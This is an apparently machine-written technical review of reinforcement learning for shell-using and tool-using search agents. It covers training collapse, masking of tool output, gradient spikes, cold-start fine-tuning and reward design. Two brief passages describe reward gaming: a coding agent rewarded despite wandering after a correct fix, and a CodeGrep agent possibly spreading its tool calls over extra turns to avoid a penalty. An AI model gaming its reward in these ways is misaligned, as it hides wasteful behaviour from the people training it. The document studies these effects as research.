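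Their breakdown helps explain why such waste might persist. Calls that added no new information were the most common problem and the least harmful to accuracy. Repeated calls and unused clues were less common but more closely associated with wrong answers. An outcome reward can discourage waste only when the waste changes the answer, so it would have the least effect on the most common kind.

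## How long tool output destabilises training

A broad command can damage a training run even if it doesn't change the answer. Its output can push a rollout past the context limit, lead the model to write improbable text, or use up the machines' memory. Researchers have studied each problem, but mostly with agents that had a Python interpreter, a search engine or ready-made functions instead of a shell.

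### Overflow and groups without a signal

When command output fills the context, the rollout ends without an answer and, in the Wikipedia experiments, scores zero. GRPO can discourage the broad command only if other rollouts in the group succeed. If all five overflow, they get the same score, so GRPO does not penalise the command.

Suppose a rollout has a 50% chance of answering correctly if it finishes, and rollouts overflow independently. With no overflows, about 3% of groups of five contain no correct answer. That share rises to 24% if half the rollouts overflow and to 77% if 90% do. Training can therefore correct occasional overflows much more easily than frequent ones.

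A group with identical rewards can still change the model, because many training objectives include a penalty for drifting from the starting model or a bonus for varied output (high entropy). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a collapse in which the advantages were zero and only the drift penalty acted on the model. Salemi and colleagues set that penalty to zero, so it can't explain their collapse.

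Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *RAGEN* that differences in reward can shrink before training collapses. They trained models of 0.5 billion parameters on three small symbolic tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop. Several of the small-task runs improved and then collapsed as varied reasoning gave way to fixed phrases, a pattern the researchers call the "Echo Trap".

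In a run with a critic on Frozen Lake, a navigation task, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, when the agent was performing almost perfectly. Average reward collapsed at step 90, when the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the model) also spiked. Training can therefore also collapse after a period with few failures.

The proposed fix, StarPO-S, combines several changes. The main one is to train only on the prompts with the most varied rewards. Keeping 75% of prompts delayed the Frozen Lake collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. The shopping agent didn't collapse even without the fix, perhaps because it started with high rewards.

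The follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), offers an explanation. The researchers sorted prompts into six equal groups by the variance of their rewards. As the variance fell, the part of the gradient that came from the task shrank, while the part from the drift penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. Updates on low-variance prompts therefore had little to do with solving the task. The model's reasoning could still look varied on any one prompt while depending less and less on the prompt itself.

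*RAGEN-2* complicates the earlier advice to watch entropy for signs of collapse. Across its runs, entropy had a slightly negative correlation with success, between −0.11 and −0.14. A measure of how closely the reasoning matched its own prompt had a stronger but still moderate correlation of +0.39.

Filtering out prompts whose rewards varied little raised the average peak success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a critic. With GRPO, filtering raised the success rate by 9 percentage points on Sokoban but lowered it by 3 on Frozen Lake. The benefit disappeared when the environment was mostly random, because differences in reward then reflected luck.

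For a shell agent, this kind of filter would discard a group in which every rollout overflows. That saves computation and avoids a useless update, but the agent still doesn't learn which command caused the overflow.

Another option is to train on tasks that the model can sometimes solve. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose average reward stayed near zero. They had the model try each problem eight times, removed those it always or never solved, and adjusted the mix of difficulties. Training on the new set raised the reward substantially.

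Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*, instead train a controller to choose where in a rollout to branch off extra attempts. They point out that extra attempts are wasted once early errors have made recovery impossible. A shell agent with a nearly full context may also be unable to recover, so branching before the broad command that filled it would make more sense.

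### Leaving unfinished rollouts out of the update

Some projects remove unfinished rollouts from the update. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent with a Bash shell, a search tool and a file editor. Its "compact filtering" ignores any rollout that reaches the context limit, the step limit or a timeout. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, the filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

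The reason lies mainly in how the reward worked, rather than in overflow itself. The reward came from running tests on the agent's patch, so an agent could happen upon a correct fix, keep exploring other files until time ran out and still be rewarded. Filtering stopped training from reinforcing that behaviour. The Wikipedia agent gets no reward without a final answer, so the same filter would remove only penalties.

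Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that discarding the longest rollouts can make an agent loop more often. Their 72-billion-parameter agent could run arbitrary shell commands, and its longest rollouts often came from repetitive loops. Discarding those rollouts removes the examples that would teach the agent to stop looping.

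They kept the long rollouts and subtracted a penalty that grows with each step beyond a threshold. If the threshold were 50 steps and the maximum 100, a successful rollout of 75 steps would score 0.5 instead of 1. The penalty can also give failed rollouts in the same group different rewards if their lengths differ. But it depends only on the number of steps, so an agent that fills its context with one enormous output in its second turn receives no penalty.

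### Masking the tool's text

Loss masking can also mean training on all of a rollout except the tool output. The software gives each token the model wrote a weight of 1 and each token of tool output a weight of 0.

Without this mask, the model learns to reproduce tool output. Suppose a 20-token command prints 40 Wikipedia passages, or about 6,800 tokens, so that the passages make up more than 99% of the text. If the rollout succeeds, an unmasked update makes the model more likely to write those passages itself, and the command has almost no weight in that update.

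Masking tool output is standard practice in these projects. Together AI does it during reinforcement learning, and *SWE-Master* (2026) does it during supervised fine-tuning of a software agent, so that the model learns to reason and act rather than to predict what a program will print.

However, masked text stays in the context and affects the probability of every later word. If those 40 passages lead the model to write a confused second command, the update includes that command in full.

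### Unfamiliar output and gradient spikes

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (*SimpleTIR*, 2025) argue that this indirect influence is enough to make training collapse. They trained models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter. Training was smooth when the model had one turn, but when it could read the interpreter's output and continue, the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed, even though they masked the output.

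They trace the problem to tool output that is unlike anything the model would write itself. In one example, the model's first turn consisted of high-probability tokens. After it read the tool output, stretches of low-probability tokens appeared in its second and third turns, and its fourth was nonsense. Each turn became part of the context for the next, so the errors accumulated.

Improbable tokens matter because they can produce large gradients. Leaving aside a factor for the length of the rollout, the size of one token's gradient, measured on the model's raw output scores, is

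ρ × |A| × √(1 − 2P(c) + Σ P(j)²)

Here A is the advantage, c is the token the model wrote, P(c) is that token's probability, and the sum covers every token the model could have written. ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The formula applies when the usual limit on updates is inactive.

With only two possible tokens, the square root is about 0.14 if the model gave the token it wrote a probability of 0.9. It is about 1.41, ten times as large, if the model gave that token a probability of 0.001.

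The ratio ρ can increase the gradient much further. If a token's probability starts at 0.5, ρ can be at most 2, but if it starts at 0.0001, a rise to 0.001 makes ρ 10. The usual limit on updates restricts such increases in successful rollouts but not in failed ones, so a failed rollout full of improbable text is especially likely to destabilise training.

Xue and colleagues fix this by dropping entire rollouts from the update if they contain a "void turn". In a void turn, the model produces neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. The table shows the best scores that a 7-billion-parameter model reached within 1,000 updates. AIME 2024 is a difficult mathematics competition and MATH500 is a broader set of problems.

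| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 20.8% | 73.1% |
| Filter by low token probability | 23.3% | 72.8% |
| Filter by high probability ratio | 26.3% | 75.0% |
| Stop at void turns but keep the rollouts | 26.1% | 77.3% |
| Remove rollouts with void turns | 50.5% | 88.4% |

Filtering directly on token probabilities helped much less, even though improbable tokens are thought to cause the instability. The researchers say the thresholds are hard to tune and the filters don't solve credit assignment, because a late failure still counts against good early turns.

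The method may not transfer well to shell search, and Xue and colleagues caution that void turns may be a poor indicator in other settings. The command `rg -F "hotel" corpus.jsonl` is a complete tool call, so the filter would let it through. If its output later caused a void turn, the filter would remove the whole rollout, including the evidence that the command was harmful.

Later results conflict with part of this account. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), Deng, Li and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia through a retriever that returned three passages at a time. All four models they trained with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps. In the two 3-billion-parameter models, response length and the share of valid searches stayed almost constant before the collapse, so growing output did not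 trigger it.

In one run, the probability the model gave to correct rollouts began to decline around step 60, while the reward was still rising, and fell sharply after step 120. The researchers attribute this to good searches inside failed rollouts. GRPO penalised those searches along with the wrong answers, which also made the correct rollouts less likely. By step 140, about 60% of incorrect rollouts began with a search that returned the same documents as a search in a correct rollout.

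The model's responses became less probable after more rounds of tool output, so tool output is still part of this explanation. But the underlying problem is shared credit, which can affect an agent even when all its searches are reasonable.

Deng and colleagues add a penalty when an update lowers the probability of an action from a rollout with zero or positive advantage. A weak version delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a version 20 times as strong prevented it. Average accuracy across seven question sets rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for the 7-billion-parameter base model, even though the 35.0% came from the best version of the model trained without the penalty, before it collapsed.

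They also argue that earlier explanations don't account for why methods with a critic are more stable. But in *RAGEN*, the critic delayed collapse on two tasks without preventing it.

### Growing variance after tool calls

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports a form of the same instability that develops more slowly. In long training runs with tools, updates on text the model wrote after reading tool output became increasingly erratic, while the usual averages for loss, reward and entropy looked healthy.

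The explanation starts with the mix of situations in the training data:

d(s) = (1 − α) × d_text(s) + α × d_tool(s)

α is the share of contexts that follow a tool call. As α grows during training, more updates come from contexts in which the reference model (the fixed model used for comparison) gives low probabilities to what the agent writes. The variance of the gradient depends on the average squared ratio between the agent's probabilities and the reference model's, so a few extreme ratios can account for most of it.

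Suppose a batch has 100 tokens, 20 of which follow tool output. Two of those 20 have a ratio of 10, and every other token has a ratio of 1. The average ratio is 1.18, but the average squared ratio is 2.98, compared with 1 without the two outliers. The 95th percentile is 1 across all 100 tokens but 10 across the 20 that follow tool output.

Microsoft therefore tracks the 95th percentile of the absolute logarithm of the ratio, separately for text before and after tool calls. In a small reproduction with an open-weight model, this figure stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily after tool calls. Constraining the tool outputs suppressed the growth.

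The proposed remedy is better monitoring and doesn't involve a new training algorithm. Microsoft released the measurements in its open-source Post-Training Toolkit, and recommends limiting drift and being able to restore an earlier version of the model.

According to the account, the problem is less likely when tool outputs follow a tight format and vary little. Limiting a shell command's output to 2,000 tokens would shorten the text, but it could be just as unfamiliar to the model. The account doesn't give the model size, name the tools or explain how the outputs were constrained.

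### Control tokens that take over

An agent also depends on a few special tokens that the software uses to detect where a tool call starts and where a turn ends. Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* that reinforcement learning can make these tokens far too likely. They trained models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 tasks from BFCL-V3, a test in which agents call functions over several turns, for example to book flights. A rollout scored 1 only if it passed every check.

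The 1.5-billion-parameter model at first kept tool calls and ordinary replies separate. Then fragments of tool-call markers began to appear in its replies. Eventually it would open a tool call and immediately end its turn. Its average score fell from 3.5% before training to zero.

The model seems to have kept much of its underlying ability. On a second test, with a different tool-call format from the one used in training, it scored 24.8%, close to the untrained model's 26.0%. On the same test in the training format, it scored zero, while the untrained model scored 31.6%.

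Hao and colleagues got the best results by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. One version fine-tunes the model on correct solutions to tasks it failed on every attempt. Another adds written analyses of its mistakes.

| Method | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 0% | 1.5% |
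| Fine-tuning once, then reinforcement learning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Alternating, with correct solutions | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Alternating, with analyses added | 25.8% | 19.5% |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored zero after a single round of fine-tuning, probably because its reinforcement-learning prompts contained an empty reasoning section that the fine-tuning examples lacked.

Alternating lowered the smaller model's score with the unfamiliar tool-call format, from 26.0% without training to 8.8% with correct solutions and 12.0% with analyses added. This might not matter much for a shell agent that always runs in the same software, but it could for one that has to work with several tool formats.

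The study's evidence for which tokens take over is stronger than its explanation of why they do. Training excluded the long-context tasks because of their length, so this kind of collapse doesn't seem to require very long tool output.

### Memory and outdated rollouts

The memory needed to process a rollout grows with its length, which may have contributed to the memory failures in the Wikipedia experiments.

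Length also affects timing. In synchronous training, every update waits for the slowest rollout. Asynchronous training avoids the wait by updating the model while long rollouts are still running. If an update takes 10 minutes and a rollout takes 45, the model will have changed four times before the rollout ends. The rollout then reflects an older model's behaviour, and the ratio ρ becomes a less reliable correction the more the two versions differ.

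The *RAGEN* experiments support collecting fresh rollouts frequently. Golubev and colleagues saw how harmful a mismatch between sampling and training can be, though theirs had a different cause. A software upgrade made their agent exclude some unlikely tokens when sampling text. Scores improved at first, declined after 5 to 10 rounds of training, and recovered once they restored the original sampling. Their training was synchronous, so the incident is not direct evidence about old rollouts.

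Shortening the context may not shorten the rollout. *ECHO* (2026) divides a rollout into segments that each fit within the context limit, with a summary of the earlier history. According to the paper, summaries allow longer rollouts but also lead to more turns, longer responses and more time spent generating them. Preventing overflow this way could therefore leave asynchronous training with more outdated data.

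### Whether broad commands caused the collapses

| Study | Tools | Instability | Did it vary tool output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salemi and colleagues | Shell | Memory failures and collapse | No |
| Golubev and colleagues | Shell, editor and search tools | Decline after a sampling change | No |
| Together AI | Shell, editor and search tool | Collapse in reward | No |
| Xue and colleagues | Python interpreter | Gradient spikes and collapse | Only the number of turns |
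| Deng and colleagues | Retriever | Falling probability of correct rollouts, then collapse | Only the number of rounds, when measuring probability |
| Wang and colleagues, *RAGEN* | Symbolic tasks and a simulated shop | Repetitive reasoning and collapse | No |
| Hao and colleagues | Function calls | Malformed tool calls | No |
| Microsoft | Not named | Growing variance after tool calls | Yes, by constraining it |

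None of these studies shows that overbroad commands caused a collapse. Salemi and colleagues come closest, because they saw broad retrieval, long contexts and collapse in the same shell agent, but they didn't vary the amount of output on its own. CodeScout-14B also used a shell, but it collapsed because it ran out of steps without submitting an answer.

The Microsoft result is the best evidence that tool output itself contributes to instability, but runs have also collapsed with short retrieved passages and on small symbolic tasks, so failure doesn't require very long output. Training agents with shell access can also succeed. Golubev and colleagues raised their agent's success on SWE-Bench Verified from 20.5% after fine-tuning to 39.0% after reinforcement learning, and Together AI's agent improved from 23% to 42% with reinforcement learning alone.

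Broad commands are therefore a plausible cause of collapse in the Wikipedia experiments, and they probably made other weaknesses in the training worse. Researchers could test this directly by training the same shell agent several times on the same questions, changing only how much output a command can return, and checking whether the runs with higher output limits collapse sooner.

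## Teaching search habits before reinforcement learning

Salemi and colleagues dealt with their collapsing runs by fine-tuning the model on 10,000 example rollouts of short, filtered searches before reinforcement learning began. They built each example backwards from the known answer. A simple alternative is to let a larger model search and keep the rollouts that end in a correct answer, but working backwards let them check what every command retrieved before the smaller model learned from it.

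### Building an example backwards

The running example in the prompts is the question of which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. The same model, Qwen3.5-27B, plays both the Tutor, which has the answer (Delhi), and the Planner, which does not.

The Tutor splits the question into smaller ones, up to a maximum of three. Here there are two: which hotel company the family belongs to, and where that company has its head office. The Tutor begins with the head office. It needs a command that retrieves a passage confirming Delhi, but it may not search for "Delhi" or any other name for the city. This command meets the rule:

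`rg -F 'Oberoi Group' corpus.jsonl | rg -F 'head office' | head -n 3`

The model then checks whether the output confirms the answer. If it doesn't, the Tutor revises the command, for up to five attempts in all. It might try a synonym such as "based in", add a filter to a search that is too broad, or remove one from a search that is too narrow.

Next, the Tutor takes the company's name from the passage it found. Because the Oberoi Group is the answer to the question about the family, the prompt also forbids searching for "Oberoi Group", or even "The Oberoi", when answering that question. It recommends searching for "Oberoi family" and filtering the results for "hotel" or "hospitality".

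Without these bans, the Tutor could find the evidence immediately by searching for "Delhi", and the smaller model would learn to search for answers it has no way of knowing.

Salemi and colleagues then put the commands in forward order. The Planner sees only the question and any earlier output, and drafts reasoning and a command. The Tutor replaces that command with the one it has already checked and edits the reasoning to lead up to it. At the first turn, the reasoning can include a guess that passages about the Oberoi family also mention hotels, but it must not name the Oberoi Group. The name is allowed at the second turn because the first output contains it. The Planner writes the final answer from the accumulated history.

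Two filters follow. The final answer must share at least one word with the reference answer, a low bar that "New York" would clear for "New Delhi". The Tutor model also reads the whole rollout and rejects it for any of four faults:

- The reasoning names a specific fact that the agent hasn't seen yet.
- A command searches for such a fact.
- The agent declares the question answered and then searches again.
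- No output supports the final answer.

General knowledge is allowed, so the agent may know that Delhi is in India but not that the Oberoi Group is based there.

The same model writes, edits and judges the examples, and some of those kept include unnecessary searches. In one published example, the question is which actress played two particular characters. After two searches, the agent writes that it seems to have the answer, but it then runs a third with a limit of 20 lines, although the prompt recommends no more than eight. In another, the agent learns that two castles are both in Scotland and then searches for a passage that mentions them together. The method makes unnecessary searches likely because the Tutor sets the number of searches before the Planner sees any results.

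### What the examples added

Salemi and colleagues took half their fine-tuning examples from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and half from HotpotQA, whose questions require at least two Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model in one pass over these examples, then trained it with 200 steps of reinforcement learning. Those steps used 256,000 rollouts, about 26 times the number of fine-tuning examples.

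The finished shell agent averaged 0.5226 across eight sets of questions, compared with 0.4945 for the best comparison agent, which used the same model with a retriever. It did best on five sets and significantly worse on one, PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things. A 4-billion-parameter version also beat its closest competitor, 0.4280 to 0.3946.

The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the training.

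| Cold-start examples | Reinforcement learning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.5226 |
| 5,000 | Yes | 0.4911 |
| 2,000 | Yes | 0.4690 |
| None | Until just before collapse | 0.3235 |
| 10,000 | No | 0.3803 |

The first 2,000 examples account for 73% of the gain from the cold start. Each extra thousand examples raised the average by about 0.007 between 2,000 and 5,000, and by about 0.006 between 5,000 and 10,000. These figures don't quite fit Salemi and colleagues' statement that improvements begin to level off after 5,000, and a larger set might have helped further.

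Imitation alone did not produce a good search agent. The fine-tuned model scored 0.3803, lower than the 0.4371 that the same base model scored with a retriever and no training. The examples were mainly useful for producing a model that reinforcement learning could improve.

The score of 0.3235 is harder to interpret because training collapsed before that version completed the full run. The low score therefore reflects both a worse start and less training. Salemi and colleagues also give no score for the untrained model with the shell, so it is unclear how much the model improved before the collapse.

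BrowseComp-Plus is the exception. The version without a cold start scored 0.3988 there, higher than the full system's 0.3422. The test has 830 questions, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Besides the larger context window and smaller collection, one possible reason is that the examples taught habits better suited to the Wikipedia file. They break each question into at most three parts, but BrowseComp-Plus questions need longer searches. BrowseComp-Plus passages are also about six times as long, so a limit of eight lines allows much more text.

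The software also cut each output to 6,000 tokens, which is less than 5% of the context window. The limit in the Wikipedia tests was 2,048 tokens, or 12.5% of that setup's smaller window.

### Whether the examples need to be so elaborate

Salemi and colleagues didn't compare their backward-built examples with ordinary successful rollouts from the 27-billion-parameter model. The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models to solve maths problems with a Python tool. They trained on either complete recorded rollouts or stitched examples, in which tool calls replace some steps of a written solution.

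On the 2025 AIME, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.8% after training on complete rollouts and 3.7% after training on stitched ones. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 18.2% and 5.2%. Yu and colleagues argue that complete rollouts show when and why to use a tool and how to recover from a failed attempt.

The Oberoi example falls between the two types. Its commands and outputs are real, but the Tutor edits the reasoning to justify a command it has already chosen. The finished rollout contains none of the Tutor's failed attempts, so the smaller model gets little practice recovering from a bad search.

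### Cold starts for very small models

*Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to find files with security flaws. The agent gets a general description of a type of flaw and can run up to 15 read-only terminal commands before submitting a list of files. The untrained models scored close to zero and produced degenerate text when asked to act as agents.

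Only 15.4% of the fine-tuning data showed an agent searching code. Another 71.5% taught reasoning about security, and the rest covered general research and instruction following. The researchers also added a training objective, semantic conditioning, which encourages the model to form similar internal representations of outputs that serve the same purpose, such as two directory listings from different repositories.

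The table gives file-level F1 on 500 tasks. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5 scored between 0.221 and 0.229 on the same tasks, depending on its reasoning setting.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With semantic conditioning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0.021 | 0.108 | 0.135 |
| 1 billion | 0.151 | 0.188 | 0.209 |
| 3 billion | 0.164 | 0.198 | 0.223 |

Imitation barely helped the smallest model until the researchers added the extra objective. Reinforcement learning then brought a modest gain at every size. It also reduced the variation between repeated tests by 42% to 65%, although the researchers tested each model only three times. They did not repeat the training, so the result doesn't show that a second training run would go equally well.

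Reinforcement learning also changed how the models searched. After fine-tuning, 27% to 32% of their commands were searches, and most of the rest read files. After reinforcement learning, searches made up 87% to 89% of commands for the two smaller models and 52% for the largest. The number of files submitted per task rose from 1.3 to 4.2 for the 350-million-parameter model and fell from 2.7 to 1.8 for the 3-billion-parameter model. By contrast, the Wikipedia agent's use of filters and exact matching hardly changed during reinforcement learning, so the habits an agent learns in a cold start persist in some cases but not in others.

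Vijay and colleagues compared untrained, fine-tuned and fully trained models. They didn't try reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, so the near-zero starting scores are their main evidence that fine-tuning was necessary.

### Weighting the useful turns

Fine-tuning normally copies the wasteful turns in an example along with the useful ones. *Small Agents with Semantic Search* describes a way to give useful turns more influence. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produces example rollouts for code localization, and each turn gets a weight based on what it retrieved:

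| Result of the turn | Weight |
|---|---|
| Finds a correct file for the first time | 1.0 |
| Looks again at a correct file | 0.6 |
| Returns only irrelevant files | 0.3 |
| Returns nothing, fails or repeats a command | 0.05 |

The weight of the final submission is its recall. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = Σ wᵢ × ℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ × nᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of turn i, ℓᵢ is the total prediction error on the words the model wrote in that turn, and nᵢ is the number of tokens in it.

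Suppose a rollout has four turns of equal length. The agent runs a search that returns nothing, then one that returns only irrelevant files, then one that finds the correct file, and then submits that file. These turns get weights of 0.05, 0.3, 1 and 1. The empty search accounts for 2% of the total weight and the successful search for 43%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would give each turn 25%.

The table shows file-level F1 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 GitHub issues. The filtered version includes only examples whose submission had an F1 of at least 0.5.

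| Model | Untrained | All examples | Filtered examples | Weighted turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.5% | 54.9% | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 7.7% | 45.2% | 43.9% | 47.1% |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 11.3% | 45.7% | 44.0% | 46.9% |

Weighting the examples did best for all three models, but it beat using them equally by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, and having examples at all mattered far more. Filtering did worse than no filtering, perhaps because, as the paper argues, unsuccessful rollouts also contain useful searches. Filtering also cut the number of examples from 13,452 to 9,124, which could also explain the lower scores.

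These weights would need adjusting for an open shell, because a command that prints 400 files, one of them correct, would get the same full weight of 1.0 as a command that prints only the correct file. This was less of a problem in these experiments because the semantic search tool returned at most 25 results.

The researchers also trained a version of Qwen3-1.7B with only ordinary terminal search. Its file-level F1 on issues in seven languages other than Python rose from 12% to 33% with weighted fine-tuning, and then to 50% with reinforcement learning. When the fine-tuning examples came only from Python projects, terminal-search agents scored 14.9 points lower on average on those languages. The agents had probably learned which Python names and patterns to look for, as well as how to search.

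### Reinforcement learning without examples

Sutawika and colleagues show that a cold start isn't always necessary. They trained CodeScout-4B and CodeScout-14B with reinforcement learning alone, starting from released Qwen3 models. The training pool contained 39,000 issues from 128 repositories, none of which appear in the tests. CodeScout-4B used 1,600 of these issues over 200 steps, and CodeScout-14B used 9,600 over 300 steps.

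The fine-tuning examples for the 1.7-billion-parameter model came from running the finished CodeScout-14B on 7,700 issues and keeping about 4,000 rollouts that named exactly the right files, modules and functions. The small model was fine-tuned on these, then trained with reinforcement learning for 100 steps.

The table shows file-level F1 on three sets of issues. SWE-Bench Pro is the hardest of them.

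| Model and stage | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | SWE-Bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, untrained | 2.4% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| 1.7 billion, after examples | 46.6% | 34.5% | 46.0% |
| 1.7 billion, after reinforcement learning | 55.5% | 41.0% | 56.6% |
| 4 billion, untrained | 49.7% | 37.0% | 47.4% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 68.5% | 51.8% | 67.0% |
| 14 billion, untrained | 43.1% | 30.1% | 38.6% |
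| 14 billion, after reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 53.6% | 71.8% |

Finding the right function is harder. On SWE-Bench Verified, function-level F1 rose from 13% to 37% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 16% to 40% for the 14-billion one. At the file level, both models performed about as well as RepoNavigator's 32-billion-parameter model, which has a purpose-built tool.

The larger models also developed consistent search habits without seeing any examples. CodeScout-14B began by using many programs, including `grep`, `find`, `wc` and `cat`. After about 200 steps, it used almost nothing but `rg` to search and `sed` to print chosen lines. This count covers only program names, so it doesn't show whether the searches became narrower.

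Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, also started reinforcement learning directly from two released models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which became CodeScout-4B, and a 30-billion-parameter coding model. The agents had an open Bash shell and a file editor, and were trained with an outcome reward. The researchers stored each task's background material as files. If a task had only one file, they added unrelated ones, so the agent had to work out which to read.

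Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 23.7 turns per task but took few useful actions. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns, and its score on questions about long documents rose from 10.5% to 17.6%. The larger model already used the shell well before training. Its average number of turns barely changed, from 9.5 to 10.0, but its score on the same questions rose from 23.9% to 36.1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore correct aimless exploration without a cold start, at least when the agent has a modest set of files to search.

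### Why some models needed examples

No study here isolates why direct training worked for CodeScout but failed for the Wikipedia agent, and the two projects differ in many ways.

| Setting | Wikipedia agent | CodeScout-4B | CodeScout-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion |
| Text to search | 14.4-gigabyte file | One repository | One repository |
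| Maximum turns | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Context window | 16,384 tokens | 40,000 tokens | 50,000 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Final answer | Text in a strict format | Separate tool | Separate tool |
| Rollouts that run out of turns | Score zero | Left out of the update | Left out of the update |

Turn limits are an unlikely explanation, since the Wikipedia agent and CodeScout-4B both had a limit of six turns. Prompt wording doesn't seem to explain it either. The published Wikipedia prompt has an instruction to limit every output, while the CodeScout prompt encourages several searches at once. If anything, the Wikipedia prompt should have made broad commands less likely.

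The effect of the starting model's strength is clearer within the CodeScout project. The smallest model scored close to zero before training, so most of its groups of attempts would probably have contained no success to learn from. Sutawika and colleagues judged that this model needed examples, but they never tried training it with reinforcement learning alone.

General weakness is a less convincing explanation for the Wikipedia agent, because its starting model is newer than both CodeScout models and larger than one of them, and the *Tmax* project trained the same model directly on terminal tasks with some success. A cold start doesn't guarantee progress either. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model stalled even though it had already learned from complete rollouts, while a newer 4-billion-parameter model improved with the same data and method.

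The amount of searchable text remains a plausible cause, especially because the CodeScout models had 2.5 to 3 times as much room for output. The BrowseComp-Plus result also fits this explanation.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, is also worth testing. The Wikipedia agent's rate was five times as high as the other project's. Both projects used a type of optimizer that adjusts for the size of the gradient, so the higher rate makes each update roughly five times as large. An occasional bad batch could then do lasting damage even if the commands were no broader.

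Some of the benefit of the cold start may come from learning the required format rather than learning to search. Every cold-start example follows that format, which could explain part of the large gain from the first 2,000 examples. Sutawika and colleagues replaced their own text format with a submission tool because the format made the reward unreliable.

An untrained model's search results can depend heavily on the surrounding software. With terminal search on SWE-Bench Lite, the untrained Qwen3-1.7B found 2.9% of the correct files in the CodeScout setup and 26.1% in the setup from *Small Agents with Semantic Search*. The latter let the model retry malformed commands and reminded it to submit. If the model still gave no answer, the software submitted the files the model had inspected. A model that looks too weak for direct reinforcement learning in one setup may therefore earn enough reward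 to learn in another.

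## Changing the reward and the assignment of credit

A cold start changes the model that reinforcement learning begins with. Several projects have instead added reward terms for tool calls and turns, or given each action its own share of the credit. None of them penalizes the agent for the amount of text its searches return, so they can affect overbroad commands only indirectly.

### CodeGrep's three rewards

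Chen and colleagues trained their 14-billion-parameter localization agent, CodeGrep, with three rewards. The agent has four turns, including one for its answer, and can make up to eight tool calls per turn. The reward uses F-beta with β = 0.5 to score the files and line ranges the agent submits. Training also takes into account c, the average number of tool calls per turn.

Version 1 reduces the reward when c is above 4:

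R = ½ × (F_files + F_lines) / max(1, c / 4)

An agent that averages eight calls per turn keeps half its score. This reduction is applied before GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, so it can change which rollout ranks highest. Suppose one rollout's answer scores 0.8 with eight calls per turn, and another's scores 0.5 with four. Their rewards become 0.4 and 0.5, so training favours the worse answer.

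The agent can also avoid the discount by taking more turns. If it makes 16 calls in two search turns and answers in a third, it averages 5.3 calls per turn and keeps 75% of its score, but it keeps the full score if it spreads those calls over three search turns and answers in a fourth, which lowers the average to 4. This may be why the finished agent used an average of 3.8 of its four turns, although Chen and colleagues don't discuss this.

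Version 2 removes the discount from the reward, which is now the average of the two F-beta scores, or zero if the agent made no tool calls. The number of calls affects the advantage instead:

A′ = A × √min(c / 4, 1)

The table compares the two factors.

| Average calls per turn | Version 1 multiplies the reward by | Version 2 multiplies the advantage by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
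| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1 |

Chen and colleagues call both factors efficiency signals, but the one in version 2 doesn't penalise excessive calls. It shrinks updates from rollouts with few calls and leaves updates from rollouts with eight calls per turn at full strength. It also scales updates from failed rollouts, so training discourages a failed rollout with few calls less than one with many.

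The idea of scaling the advantage came from Pan and colleagues, who found that small models quickly learned to make as many parallel calls as possible, often by duplicating them. They scaled advantages by the average number of calls per turn so that the model would first learn to use a small number well. They don't give a formula, but it may differ from the one in version 2, because that one gives less weight to rollouts with few calls.

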